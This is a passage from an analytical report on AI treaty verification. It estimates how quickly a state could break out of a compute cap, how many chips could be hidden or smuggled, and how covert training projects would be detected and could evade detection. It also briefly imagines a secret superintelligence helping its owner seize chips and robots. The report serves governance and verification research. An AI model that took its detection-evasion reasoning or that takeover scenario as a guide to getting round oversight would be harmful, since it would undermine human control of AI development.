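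Both the draft by Scher and colleagues and Plan A would shorten this stage because they concentrate chips in known data centres to make them easy to count. A violator would start with chips already gathered and connected to power. Keeping the facilities small, or limiting the connections inside them, would restore some of the delay.

### Experiments and failed runs

Developers test their method at smaller scale before committing their chips to a final run. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, said "you want to be sure" about the choice of algorithms before spending so much on one run. Much of this testing is done in derisking runs, trial runs that prepare for the large one.

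Denain and Wu measured how AI developers split their research and development compute spending between final training runs and other work. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this compute, of which about $500 million, or 9.6%, went into the final runs of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% if the final runs of its Hailuo models are excluded.

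These shares allow a rough correction to the table. With OpenAI's share, a programme that included the ten-day run on 1.5 million chips would need those chips for about 100 days, and one that included the 29-day run on 500,000 chips would need them for about 300. With MiniMax's share, the figures would be 43 and 129 days. Denain and Wu point out that they measured spending rather than FLOP, and that chips sit idle more often during experiments. Spending is more useful here because breakout time depends on how long the chips are occupied, and a rented chip costs the same per hour whether it is busy or idle.

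OpenAI's pattern probably overstates the work a breakout needs. The company was developing several products and looking for methods it would use in later years, while a state in a breakout needs only one good model. If the state already had the best methods when the agreement froze development, it could skip most of the exploration and do only enough testing to trust the training run.

A state below the frontier could in theory copy the methods it lacks, by reading published work or training on the output of stronger models, and so spend proportionally less on experiments. MiniMax's high share fits that idea, and Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for training. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu conclude that three companies are too few to settle the question. Copying would become harder if the agreement stopped the leaders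 from releasing new models.

More chips speed up experiments less than they speed up the final run. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower country that is six months behind a leader that has stopped, and needs 12 months to catch up. Both numbers are inputs taken from the AI Futures Project, so neither is evidence about real countries. In the model, the follower's compute doubles every six months. After two years it has sixteen times as much, but its catch-up time falls only to 5.7 months. A follower that starts with as much compute as the leader needs 4.4 months.

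Gan built the model to study secret advances, but the limits on research speed also apply to an open breakout. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so four times the chips make research twice as fast. The exact exponent is a guess, but research seems to speed up less than proportionally with compute, because researchers have to interpret the results of each round of experiments before they can plan the next.

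Berg and Ho argue that a run a thousand times larger than its predecessors involves scaling experiments and derisking runs that have to happen in sequence. They think this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed far more human effort than expected.

A state with a large chip stock can take more risks. If a run on 100,000 chips fails at the end, the state loses almost five months. With 1.5 million chips it loses ten days, so it might sensibly skip some of the derisking and try again if something goes wrong. A run that goes smoothly can still produce a disappointing model. Transformer reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but that assessments didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that it lacked algorithmic improvements its competitors had. If so, a state that matched Grok 4's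 FLOP without good methods would get a weaker model than it hoped for.

### Post-training and overlapping stages

Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining because the model spends much of the time generating its own attempts at a task. Denain and Wu assume 5–20% utilisation for it in their main text but 1–10% in their appendix. If post-training needs a tenth of Grok 4's total FLOP, it takes 500,000 chips 12 days at 10% utilisation and almost four months at 1%, which is far longer than the final run itself.

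Testing is easier to shorten, because a government in a hurry can drop the safety evaluations a company would run before a release. The government still has to find out whether the model can do what it was built for, such as research without human help. If the model takes weeks to demonstrate that, more chips won't shorten the test much.

Several stages can overlap. Experiments can start on clusters that are already connected while engineers gather the remaining chips. Staff can prepare the data and post-training tasks during the experiments, and practise post-training on a partly trained copy of the model while the final run continues. A large state can also run many experiments side by side. The final run can't sensibly start until the method is settled and the cluster is ready, and post-training can't finish until the final run has. So the total is roughly

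time to take control + the longer of gathering and experiments + final run + remaining post-training and testing.

The final run may take up only a small part of that total. In an invented example, a state has 500,000 H100e. It needs one week to remove the inspectors, sixteen weeks for experiments, just over four weeks for the final run, and six weeks for post-training and testing. Gathering its chips takes eight weeks, which overlap with the experiments, so the breakout takes about 27 weeks. If the state has three times as many chips and experiments speed up by the square root of three, as in Gan's model, experiments take about nine weeks and the final run takes less than a week and a half. The breakout then takes about 18 weeks, so tripling the chips shortens it by only a third.

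Because the breakout is open, nearly all of those 18 or 27 weeks would be available for a response. A state that had already settled on its method and kept its chips in clusters ready for training would need less time than either example. The final run matters most for a state with 100,000 chips or fewer, which might spend longer on it than on any other stage.

### A national project as the upper case

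Berg and Ho (Epoch AI, July 2025) estimated how large a training run the United States could carry out if the government pooled the private sector's chips and spent as heavily as it did on the Manhattan Project or Apollo. Apollo spending peaked at about 0.8% of GDP, which would be $244 billion a year today. Spending that much for three years would pay for a 100-day run of about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. They also projected from Nvidia's sales that the United States would have about 27 million H100e by the end of 2027, which would allow a run of similar size. Their headline estimate is a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 400 times Grok 4's.

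Twenty-seven million chips could repeat the Grok 4 run in 13 hours. Over 100 days, the formula gives about 0.9 × 10^29 FLOP, less than half the headline figure. Berg and Ho's spending estimate assumes lower-precision arithmetic, with 8 bits per number instead of 16, which doubles a chip's output. Doubling the formula's result gives about 1.8 × 10^29 FLOP, close to the headline figure.

The 27 million chips that Berg and Ho projected for the end of 2027 may already exist. If the world had about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, and five American companies held around 71% of them, as Epoch AI estimates, those companies had about 14 million. Computing capacity has since grown 2.6 times in a year, according to a headline figure in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If the five companies grew at that rate, they now hold about 37 million. The comparison isn't exact, because some of those chips are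 abroad and Berg and Ho counted mainly Nvidia's.

Berg and Ho also estimated that a project of that size would need 7.4 GW of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Power plants above 3 GW have taken about five years to build, but developers had already planned 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity for 2027. The government could also use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it put its own orders first, to get equipment faster or take power from nearby plants. Berg and Ho concluded that chips would run short before electricity did.

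The 7.4 GW estimate may be too low. The calculation multiplies the chips' peak power by the 40% utilisation rate, as if a chip running at 40% of its peak speed drew 40% of its peak power. For Grok 4, Epoch AI assumed that chips in training draw about three-quarters of their peak power. On that assumption, the project would need about 14 GW, more than the planned 8.8 GW.

Both figures assume that every chip is in one place, which Berg and Ho chose as the hardest case. In a breakout from an existing stock, the chips already have power where they are, so electricity becomes a limit only if the state wants to concentrate them. Even a much smaller cluster of 1.5 million H100s would strain a single site's power supply. At the rates Epoch assumed for Grok 4, it would draw about 1.9 GW in training, as much as the total capacity of all OpenAI's data centres at the end of 2025. Newer chips need less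 power for the same work. A state could avoid concentrating so much power demand by spreading the run over several sites, but the connections between them would be slower.

### How the endpoint changes the answer

The choice of target affects the estimate more than utilisation or power does. The next table uses the same speed and 40% utilisation as the earlier examples and changes only the target and the number of chips.

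| Target | 100,000 H100e | 500,000 | 1.5 million | 27 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (training cap in Scher and colleagues' draft) | 7 hours | 84 minutes | 28 minutes | under 2 minutes |
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 146 days | 29 days | 10 days | 13 hours |
| 4 × 10^27 (growth trend, late 2026) | 3.2 years | 234 days | 78 days | 4 days |
| 2 × 10^29 (Berg and Ho's national project) | 160 years | 32 years | 11 years | 7 months |

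The times in the top row are too short to matter for a large state. In the bottom row, the final run takes seven months even with the whole national stock, and could well be the longest stage. As algorithms improve, a given capability needs less compute and moves up the table. If efficiency triples each year, then after three years a state could match Grok 4 with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take 100,000 chips only five days.

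A FLOP target can mislead even when nobody has cheated. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less compute in its final training run than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, while OpenAI's yearly spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion. Outsiders who looked only at final runs would have thought OpenAI's effort was shrinking when it was growing. A breakout aimed at automated AI research could mislead them in the same way, because the largest run might be modest while most of the chips might be used for experiments and reinforcement learning. Governments would do better to estimate the time left from how much total computation the state's chips can do in a month and how far its researchers are from a method that works.

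## How much computing power could be hidden, and how fast a covert project could go

An open breakout starts from a stock of chips that other governments have already counted. In a sneakout, they have to estimate how many chips went uncounted and how much progress a covert project could make with them. Chip smuggling gives some evidence about the number of chips. The estimate of progress depends mostly on an assumption about how research speed varies with computing power, and a modest change in that assumption can change the estimate by decades.

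### Diversion before the count

The best time to hide chips is before the agreement takes effect, when a state has no duty to declare anything, no inspectors are present, and chips change hands every day in ordinary trade. A government can then buy through front companies, or tell a domestic firm to move servers to another building, without violating the agreement. Once it is in force, a state that wanted more hidden chips would have to divert them from a supply chain that Plan A's auditors watch from the factory to the declared data centre. The hidden stock is therefore likely to be largest around the agreement's first day and to shrink afterwards as chips wear out.

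Public information is a poor basis for the initial count. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) collected public data on more than 500 systems and estimated that these made up only 10–20% of all AI supercomputers. Plan A instead relies on physical size and sales records. According to *Introducing Plan A*, most chips sit in data centres too large and power-hungry to hide, and investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. But the recorded buyer may no longer have the chips, and a state with a year to prepare can make such discrepancies more common.

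The count also has to become more accurate as the world's stock grows. Tracing 98.5% of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 would leave 300,000 untraced. Tracing the same share of 200 million, the stock that Plan A's scenario assumes for the start of 2029, would leave 3 million. To keep the untraced amount at 300,000, investigators would have to trace 99.85%.

### The Plan A estimate

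Plan A's supplement on covert projects estimates, with 80% confidence, that a competent Chinese effort could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation". The estimate assumes that the diversion began a year before the deal and that the United States enforced the plan competently. One of the plan's authors puts the median at roughly 0.5% and thinks an American project could probably hide a similar share, though the team has analysed that case less closely.

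The condition about unambiguous evidence is important because American intelligence might suspect a much smaller diversion, but a government that wanted the deal might not abandon it on suspicion alone. The estimate also leaves out the chance that someone discovers the project after it starts.

The authors' figures don't match at first sight. The table converts them to a common base of 200 million H100e.

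| Figure | Share of world compute | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end of the interval | 0.1% | 200,000 |
| Covert project in the scenario | 0.25% | 500,000 |
| Median, given as a share | 0.5% | 1 million |
| Median, given as a number of chips | 0.75% | 1.5 million |
| Upper end of the interval | 1.4% | 2.8 million |
| Untraced chips in *Introducing Plan A* | 1.5% | 3 million |

The two medians agree if the world has 300 million H100e. Growth from 20 million at the end of 2025 to 200 million three years later is about 2.2-fold a year, and at that rate the total would reach 300 million around the middle of 2029. So the medians may refer to slightly different dates. The AI Futures Project's scenario uses 500,000 chips for its covert project, which is well inside the interval but only a third of the median estimate of what China could divert. Some of the difference could reflect chips lost to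 later detection, because the 1.5 million does not subtract those.

The 1.5% figure for untraced chips looks like a cautious bound, since it is close to the upper end of the interval. But *Introducing Plan A* applies it first to all existing chips and later to China's chips alone, a much smaller total. According to figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China had about 9% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If it had the same share in 2029, 1.5% of its chips would be about 270,000 H100e. The supplement's interval refers to world compute, so the 1.5% probably applies to all the world's chips, which would mean China was hiding about a sixth of its own.

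### Evidence from smuggling

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The smuggling that followed is the nearest thing to a real test of how many chips can disappear from their sellers' records. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025 (90% interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million), about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

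Epoch AI built two estimates of the same quantity. One starts with chips diverted from legitimate supply chains. Indictments and press investigations allege that about 282,000 H100e of chips were diverted or are missing, and two cases account for nearly 90% of that. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips (about 141,000 H100e) through a front company, although the indictment explicitly places only $510 million of servers in China. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, of which Nvidia could catalogue about 86,000. The missing 50,000 amount to about 111,000 H100e, and nobody has proved that they went to China.

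Epoch AI then discounted the allegations for error and scaled them up for undetected smuggling. In a rough calculation, three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the rest come to about 190,000 H100e. If 80% of the reporting is accurate, 152,000 remain. Epoch AI's median guess is that investigators detect a quarter of diverted chips, so the total would be about 610,000. Its simulation, which draws each uncertain input at random many times, gives a median of 530,000.

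The detection rate has the largest effect on the rough estimate, which falls from 1.5 million to 190,000 as the rate rises from 10% to 80%, the range Epoch AI gives. The guess of 25% draws on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), but chip smuggling may not resemble either.

The other estimate starts from resale inside China, where journalists have found brokers advertising the chips. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in 2024, between 38 and 150, by the number of chips each sold a year, which could be from about 200 to 12,000. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gave a median of 700,000 H100e, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging their random draws, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. It acknowledges that averaging narrows the interval, so the true uncertainty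 is probably somewhat wider than the published range.

Earlier estimates are similar, but they are not independent checks. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and estimated 452,000 H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method for its resale estimate.

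The low end of Epoch AI's range for smuggled compute, 290,000 H100e, is about 1.4% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. That matches the largest share that Plan A estimates China could hide. Commercial smugglers may therefore already have moved a larger share than Plan A allows for, and no one has shown that they were following a state plan.

This doesn't refute the Plan A estimate, because smuggled chips aren't necessarily hidden. Selling restricted chips isn't illegal inside China, so buyers have little reason to hide them from their own government, and many of the chips probably run in ordinary data centres that inspectors could visit. American officials may know where some of them are. Fortune's *How one AI company is helping businesses navigate Trump's new tariff chaos* (2026) describes a report that the United States believes DeepSeek trained its V4 model on restricted Nvidia chips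 at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The officials were unsure exactly how DeepSeek got the chips, so they seem to have found the site without the sales records that the count depends on.

By 2029 the chips smuggled so far would also be a much smaller share of the total. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about 0.33% of 200 million, which is inside Plan A's interval and below its median share. Those 660,000 chips would still outnumber the 500,000 in the scenario, though many would be four or five years old. So China could equip the scenario's covert project with chips that smugglers have already delivered, if it could keep them working and uncounted.

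### How much slower a small project would be

In a simple model, research speed is proportional to compute raised to some power a, so a project with a fraction f of the leaders' compute works at f^a times their speed. If a is 1, half the compute gives half the speed. Gan's model of a country catching up uses 0.5, and 0.7 is a reasonable value for someone who thinks compute matters more.

The AI Futures Project assumes that about half of the 200 million H100e do AI research, so 500,000 hidden chips would be one two-hundredth of the research compute. The slowdown is then

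200^0.5 ≈ 14 or 200^0.7 ≈ 41.

| Hidden stock (H100e) | Share of research compute | Times slower, exponent 0.5 | Times slower, exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1/500 | 22 | 77 |
| 500,000 | 1/200 | 14 | 41 |
| 1.5 million | 1/67 | 8 | 19 |
| 3 million | 1/33 | 6 | 12 |

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the pause takes full effect in early 2030. Without a deal, superintelligence would arrive in 2031, so a covert Chinese project seems to have a year of work left. Yet the branch about that project appeared to put its success at around 2044. When a reader asked why one year of work should take more than ten, the AI Futures Project answered that compute is a key driver of progress and the covert project has very little of it. The simple model gives the same date, because a year of work at one-fourteenth of the speed takes 14 years. The AI Futures Project's own model has more parts,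 so the exact match is partly luck.

With the median of 1.5 million chips and an exponent of 0.5 as before, the year of work takes eight years and ends around 2038. *Introducing Plan A* claims that a covert project with the hidden 1.5%, or 3 million chips, would need "somewhere north of a decade". With the same exponent, that project would take only six years. The claim holds if the exponent is 0.7, which gives 12 years, or if something else slows the project enough.

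The missing year is a year of progress in an all-out race, when more chips arrive every month and AI systems do more and more of the research. A covert project with a fixed stock of chips would have neither advantage to the same degree, so it would need more than a year to do the same work. If AI systems do most of the research, they also need chips to run on, so a project with fewer chips has fewer researchers and fewer experiments, which pushes the exponent towards 1.

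A covert project would need less time if the deal started late. If the leaders were three months from superintelligence when the deal began, a covert project slowed fourteenfold would get there in three and a half years. People at the AI Futures Project accept this, and say that covert projects become much more worrying if the deal starts after AI has begun to accelerate its own development. Methods that leak from open research would also shorten the time. The estimate of more than a decade therefore assumes that governments act early, but the deal in the scenario starts only about a year before the deadline.

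Chips may not last as long as the project needs them. One critic of Plan A believes that most break after about five years of use. If so, 500,000 H100e at 40% utilisation could perform about 3 × 10^28 FLOP in their lifetime, enough for about 60 runs the size of Grok 4's. But if frontier runs kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4, a single run at the start of 2029 would need about 1.4 × 10^29 FLOP, more than four times the hidden chips' lifetime total. The five-year lifetime is an impression rather than a measurement, and a careful project could keep spare chips or run them gently. A plan that lasts 14 years would still need replacements.

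### How dangerous a small stock is

All these slowdowns compare the covert project with an unrestrained race. In absolute terms, 500,000 H100e could still repeat the Grok 4 training run in about four weeks, and they could perform 10^26 FLOP in six days. Epoch AI estimates that the first model to use more than 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, released in February 2025.

Whether that is dangerous depends on what everyone else has. In Plan A, the declared data centres keep growing and the leading models are available worldwide, so a secret copy of a 2025 model would be nearly worthless. Kokotajlo argued to Rodriguez and Cox that a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. Under a strict cap, the same chips would matter much more. Nobody else could legally exceed the 10^24 FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' draft, but the covert project could pass it in an hour and a half.

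The AI Futures Project used a version of this argument against a critic who wanted to destroy most AI chips and the factories that make them. It replied that under Plan A, a covert project with 100,000 GPUs would gain little geopolitical advantage, but that in a world without a chip industry, the same project might improve its algorithms by a factor of ten or a hundred during the 2030s and be a few years from automating AI research by 2040.

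The critic thought such a project unlikely, since two governments frightened enough to destroy their own factories would probably be too frightened to cheat. The critic also argued that a secret superintelligence would be less dangerous in that world because it would have so few resources. In Plan A, it could help its owner seize a few percent of an enormous stock of chips and use an existing economy of robots. Without those chips and robots, the owner would have to build factories and drones where others could see them.

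The two sides describe different stages, and both could be right. A strict cap makes secret research more valuable, because competitors aren't advancing, but it also makes the results harder to turn into power. Which effect is larger depends on whether better software is enough to win by itself, as it would be if a state could disable its rivals' weapons through cyberattacks and so didn't need the robots.

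A more basic disagreement is whether progress requires a lot of compute. A common rough estimate for the human brain is one petaFLOP (10^15 operations) per second, which is almost exactly the speed of one H100. On that estimate, 1.5 million hidden H100e have the raw speed of 1.5 million brains, but the project lacks an equally efficient method. One participant in the discussion of Plan A thought that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, which would keep a small project slow. Another expected researchers to find a learning algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. If that happened, the table of slowdowns would no longer apply, and 0.1% of the world's chips might be as dangerous as 1.4%.

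In the scenario, the AI Futures Project gives a covert project less than a 10% chance of both staying hidden and moving fast enough to win, and concludes that a state would do better not to try. One of the plan's authors separately estimates a roughly 20% risk that, in the first ten years, a covert project overtakes AI development under the deal or comes close enough to force the other parties to react.

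The two figures measure different things. The 20% includes near misses and presumably covers larger diversions than the one in the scenario. But it is also lowered by the chance that nobody tries, which the same author says may be high. If the chance of an attempt were 50%, a 20% overall risk would mean that an attempt had a 40% chance of overtaking the deal or nearly doing so. That is hard to reconcile with a central estimate of more than a decade, unless that estimate is very uncertain. The 20% seems the better figure for planning, because it allows for the possibility that the model behind the central estimate is wrong.

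The conclusion that cheating isn't worthwhile also assumes that the cheater wants to win outright. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that slowing the United States could be a goal in itself, so China could sign the deal, run a covert project, and benefit even if the project produced nothing. That works only if being discovered would do China little harm. If discovery ended the deal, China would return to a race that, on the scenario's assumptions, it had been losing.

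## How a covert project would be detected, and how soon

A covert project that needs ten years to reach its goal has to stay hidden for most of that time. Other governments could look for it in chip sales records, satellite images and electricity data. They could also send inspectors or rely on insiders to report it. Most of these methods work much better on large sites than on small ones.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six "layers" of verification and argue that each could eventually be enough on its own to verify compliance. Three rely on hardware: security features built into chips, taps on the connections between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. The hardware layers help most with chips that inspectors can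 already reach. Chips that a state hid before the agreement would have no taps or sensors on them, so finding a covert project depends mainly on people and on chip records. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open sources as less robust supplements.

### Chip records

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends both tracking chips and searching for secret data centres. It says tracking is likely to be more reliable, because covert data centres may be hard to find, whereas the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) add in *How to Catch a GPU* that good tracking makes the search for hidden chips a one-off task, because investigators then only have to find those that existed when the agreement began.

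Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace all but about a million, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A member of MIRI's team guesses that monitoring under its proposed agreement would miss between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e. But ownership records don't show where the chips are. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres, which covers only large sites, accounts for about 15% of them.

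Once tracking is in place, auditors might notice a missing batch of chips within days or weeks, when the factory's and data centre's counts don't match. Sales made before tracking began are harder to reconstruct. According to Epoch AI, the Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips between April and July 2025. Such reports show how fast chips are disappearing, but not which buildings they went to.

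Customs data and bank records can fill some of the gaps. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes that banks flag large purchases of AI hardware and that investigators compare these with import records. Both sources work poorly when buyers use shell companies, and customs data also miss chips made domestically.

### Satellite images and electricity

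A data centre turns all the electricity it uses into heat. A site drawing about 10 MW (roughly 10,000 H100e) typically needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a site of this size fits into about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. At 1,000 H100e the cooling equipment looks like a supermarket's or a hospital's, and 100 H100e fit in a shipping container.

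In one test, a classifier that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their detection threshold of 10,000 chips rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. The threshold also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. They can't rule out that a state could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

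Satellites can photograph a site without the state's permission, and they can reveal a new one while it is still under construction. If building takes four months, as it did for xAI's first Colossus cluster, analysts could spot the site before its chips start running. They would have much less to notice if the chips went into an existing building. Analysts also have to know where to look, and 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some data centres are too obscure to appear in news reports or databases.

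Electricity records can help reveal a covert data centre because data centres draw a high, steady load day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a large Nebraska site with 237 MW of computing equipment. At that site's ratio of power to chips, the 500,000 H100e in Plan A's scenario would draw about 500 MW. This is about twice the Nebraska figure, so a single site for the whole project would be very conspicuous.

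At 10 MW, many more legitimate sites could be mistaken for a covert project. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above that size worldwide, and the United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, which have similarly steady loads. Electricity data could therefore leave investigators with perhaps one or two thousand places to check. The suspected state may also control the utility that holds the records, in which case foreign governments would have to obtain them by espionage.

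A complete map of data centres wouldn't show what their chips were doing. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states acting on their own can learn the broad outline of each other's computing and power investments, but can't reliably learn the details of the computations.

### Inspections, informants and intelligence

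An inspection can prove a suspected violation within days, but someone has to suspect it first. Governments may also be reluctant to demand inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of another, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

Chips leave less evidence than uranium. In 2003, inspectors in Iran found enriched uranium by swabbing for microscopic particles, which can survive a thorough cleaning. Servers leave no such residue once removed, so inspectors who arrive late may find only power lines and cooling equipment that a lawful business could have used.

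Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes as simple and ready to use, and say their effectiveness depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who exposed misconduct at Merrill Lynch received a total of $83 million. Someone who reports a secret state project in an authoritarian country, however, faces much worse than losing a job, and the state can block contact with inspectors. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews, so that a worker with something to report doesn't have to approach inspectors first.

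Researchers may be easier to follow than chips. MIRI puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000, of whom a few hundred are probably critical. The MIRI team member quoted above guesses that without the top 500, progress in frontier algorithms would fall to about a third of its current rate. If many of them stopped publishing or changed jobs without explanation, other governments would have a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin warning that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. This clue weakens as AI systems take over research, because a covert project then needs fewer well-known people.

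Intelligence agencies can work without the suspected state's cooperation. An intercepted message or a recruited engineer might expose a project in its first month, or the agencies might learn nothing for years. Baker and colleagues note that intelligence is hard for third parties to verify. An agency may be certain of a violation but unable to show an ally its evidence without losing the source, so its government can know about the project long before the rest of the coalition does.

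### How the chances add up

If all these sources together give a constant detection rate of h per year, an undiscovered project has a chance h × dt of being exposed in any short period dt, and a chance e^(−ht) of staying hidden for t years. At h = 0.3, the chance of staying hidden is 74% after one year, 30% after four and 9% after eight. Half of all such projects would be detected within about 2.3 years.

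The detection rates of independent sources add up, so five sources with a rate of 0.06 per year each give a total of 0.3 per year. With only one of these sources, a project would have a 79% chance of staying hidden for four years. Wasil and colleagues compare combining sources to stacking slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice covers holes in the others.

The detection rate of 0.3 per year is only an illustration, but it shows why an early agreement helps. The covert project in Plan A's scenario needs about fourteen years at the slowdown in the previous section, and it would have a 1.5% chance of staying hidden that long. If the agreement started so late that the project needed only three and a half years, the chance would be 35%.

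These figures are optimistic because the sources tend to fail together. A smaller site has less visible cooling, draws less power and employs fewer people who might talk. A government with a strong security service can silence informants, turn away inspectors and withhold electricity records.

Correlation matters most over long periods. Suppose that a project is equally likely to be careless, with a detection rate of 0.55 a year, or careful, with a rate of 0.05. The average is still 0.3, but the chance of staying hidden for four years rises from 30% to 46%, and for fourteen years from 1.5% to 25%. After the first few years, nearly all the projects still hidden are careful ones, so a decade without detection is less reassuring than a single rate of 0.3 would imply. The rate could also rise with time, as staff leave and the project has to replace worn-out chips.

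### The record of covert weapons programmes

Secret nuclear and biological programmes are the best available check on these numbers. The starting dates below are approximate.

| Programme | Period hidden | Years | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz | 2000–2002 | 2 | An exile group's announcement |
| Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow | 2006–2009 | 3 | Western intelligence |
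| Syria's reactor at Al Kibar | 2001–2007 | 6 | Photographs from inside the building |
| Iraq's nuclear weapons programme | 1982–1991 | 9 | Defeat in war, then a defector and inspectors |
| Soviet biological weapons programme, after the 1972 treaty | 1973–1989 | 16 | A defector |

Five exposures in 36 years of hiding are about 0.14 a year, less than half the illustrative rate of 0.3. At 0.14 a year, a project has a 57% chance of staying hidden for four years. The rate falls to about 0.1 if Iran's centrifuge programme is counted from its start in 1985 instead of from the construction of Natanz.

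Five cases are too few for a precise estimate of the detection rate, and the way they were selected biases it in both directions. Leaving out programmes that were never found makes the estimate too high, but these cases are famous partly because several of them lasted so long, which makes it too low. An AI project would also face better satellites than Iraq did in the 1980s, and it would need far more electricity than a hall of centrifuges.

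The cases also show that evidence can go unexplained for a long time. American analysts had seen the Syrian building in satellite images but couldn't tell what it was until the photographs reached them. In Iraq, international inspectors regularly visited the declared nuclear site at Tuwaitha throughout the 1980s but had no right to search its other buildings. In 1979, an anthrax leak killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and the Soviet government blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected a weapons plant, but the first defector with inside knowledge didn't arrive until ten years later.

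Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount's 2014 article *Misestimation* examines why American intelligence failed to predict the course of foreign nuclear programmes. Intelligence services sometimes underestimate a programme and sometimes report one that does not exist, and the United States made both errors over Iraq. It greatly underestimated the Iraqi nuclear programme before 1991, and in 2002 its intelligence agencies wrongly judged that Iraq was rebuilding it. Governments that remember the second mistake will want stronger evidence before they act on a suspected AI project, and gathering it takes time.

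### Small sites and the memory threshold

Spreading training over many small sites weakens any detection method that depends on finding large facilities. Harack and colleagues pessimistically assume that such training loses little efficiency, and conclude that verification would have to cover small data centres too.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) adds a memory threshold to the registration rule in MIRI's proposed agreement. The original rule covered any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The new version also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, which is the total for 16 H100s at 80 GB each. MIRI claims that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware and forces the violator to use five times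 as many sites, because each site can hold fewer chips.

Both figures come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to scales nobody has tried. MIRI published the summary before the full research report. Doubling the cost probably wouldn't deter a government, so the number of sites matters more. If each site added equally and independently to the risk of exposure, having five times as many would raise the detection rate from 0.3 to 1.5 per year, and the chance of staying hidden for four years would fall from 30% to about 0.2%. Sites under one organisation share the same precautions, so detection would improve by less than this.

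MIRI also argues that the operation would need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians, and that no government could guarantee that all the technicians would keep quiet. That seems likely, but a project could stay secret for years without such a guarantee. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, and sixteen years passed before one of its senior scientists defected and described it to the West.

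## Breakout by improving models already held under a cap

The calculations for open breakout assumed that a state trains a new model from scratch. But a cap on training runs leaves existing models in place, so a state that abandons the agreement may be able to start from the best model it holds and skip the final run. With 100,000 H100e, post-training that uses a hundredth of Grok 4's training compute takes six days even at 10% utilisation, while repeating Grok 4's whole run at 40% takes 146 days.

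A state can improve a finished model by changing its weights, through reinforcement learning or through *fine-tuning*, which is a short extra round of training on selected examples. It can also leave the weights alone and let the model use more computation on each question, by reasoning at greater length or by producing many answers and submitting the best. Or it can improve the *scaffolding*, the software around a model that gives it tools or a memory, or lets several copies work together.

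### Compute-equivalent gain

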